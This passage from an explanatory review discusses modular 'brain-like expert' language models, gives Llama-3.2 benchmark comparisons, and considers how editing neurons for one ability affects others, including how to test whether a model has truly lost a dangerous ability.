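| Llama-3.2 1B | Ordinary | 36.8% | 4.8% | 29.7% | 30.4% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | Experts without roles | 30.5% | 3.7% | 27.1% | 27.4% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | Brain-like experts | 34.7% | 4.6% | 31.2% | 29.8% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | Ordinary | 58.0% | 14.4% | 48.6% | 44.1% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | Experts without roles | 51.6% | 12.3% | 45.2% | 42.2% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | Brain-like experts | 57.2% | 13.0% | 45.4% | 42.0% |

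Experts with assigned roles did clearly better on word problems than experts without them, but the brain-like design mostly offset the performance lost by splitting the model. The ordinary 3B model scored higher than the brain-like version on all four benchmarks, though the difference on word problems is within the margin of error. With the 1B model, the brain-like version scored higher only on MMLU.

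AlKhamissi and colleagues report further gains from removing the least relevant expert. For MMLU and BBH, they chose the best result from removing at most one expert, which probably overstates the benefit somewhat.

Built-in modules also don't always take on their intended roles. When the experts had separate MLP blocks but shared attention heads, they failed to specialize in both the 3B model and a 1.7B model. AlKhamissi and colleagues have not yet tried the design on anything larger than 3B. They also added the modules to models that had already done most of their learning, so the results can't show whether separation would help from the start of training.

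Strong functional competence doesn't require built-in separation. Models designed without it, such as the six that Han and colleagues studied, also reason well. Many recent models do contain experts, but mainly for efficiency, and nobody assigns those experts to grammar or logic.

It is still unclear whether *emergent* separation is necessary. Capable models had clearer domains than GPT-2. This could be because specialization helps models reason, because learning to reason produces specialization, or because the method works poorly on models that fail the tasks. It would help to compare models that are equally large and well trained but differ in how much they separate their abilities. If the more specialized models reasoned no better, the hypothesis that separation helps would be much weaker.

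### Changing one ability without harming another

Developers would like to improve or remove one ability without affecting the rest. The experiments by Han and colleagues make this look feasible, because changing a few neurons important to one domain had little effect on other domains. But as developers change more neurons, the side effects grow faster than the intended effects.

Li and Subramani think their results should worry people who edit models or intervene on them for safety, because they often assume that a circuit serves one behavior. Editing whole components may affect almost every task. Editing only the neurons shared by a task's examples is more selective, but it misses most of the neurons that matter in any one example. Such an edit could work on the prompts used to find the neurons and fail on others.

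If reasoning uses the output of a language system, changes to a model's reasoning are less likely to harm its grammar than changes to its language system are to harm its reasoning. The results of removing the brain-like experts fit this pattern.

Experts with known roles also make a model easier to steer. AlKhamissi and colleagues made a model's answers more empathetic by keeping only the social and language experts, and more analytical by keeping only the logic and language experts. Their evidence is a few sample answers, and it would be useful to know how often accuracy drops when the tone changes.

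An edit can also be too selective. In the double addition experiment, removing the weights for a + b made accuracy on that sum collapse, but the network could still work out c + d almost perfectly. Someone who tested only a + b might have concluded that the network could no longer add. The same mistake is possible with the facts that Elhelo and colleagues removed in only one question format. So before developers conclude that a model has lost a dangerous ability, they should test it with kinds of prompts that they didn't use to find the weights.
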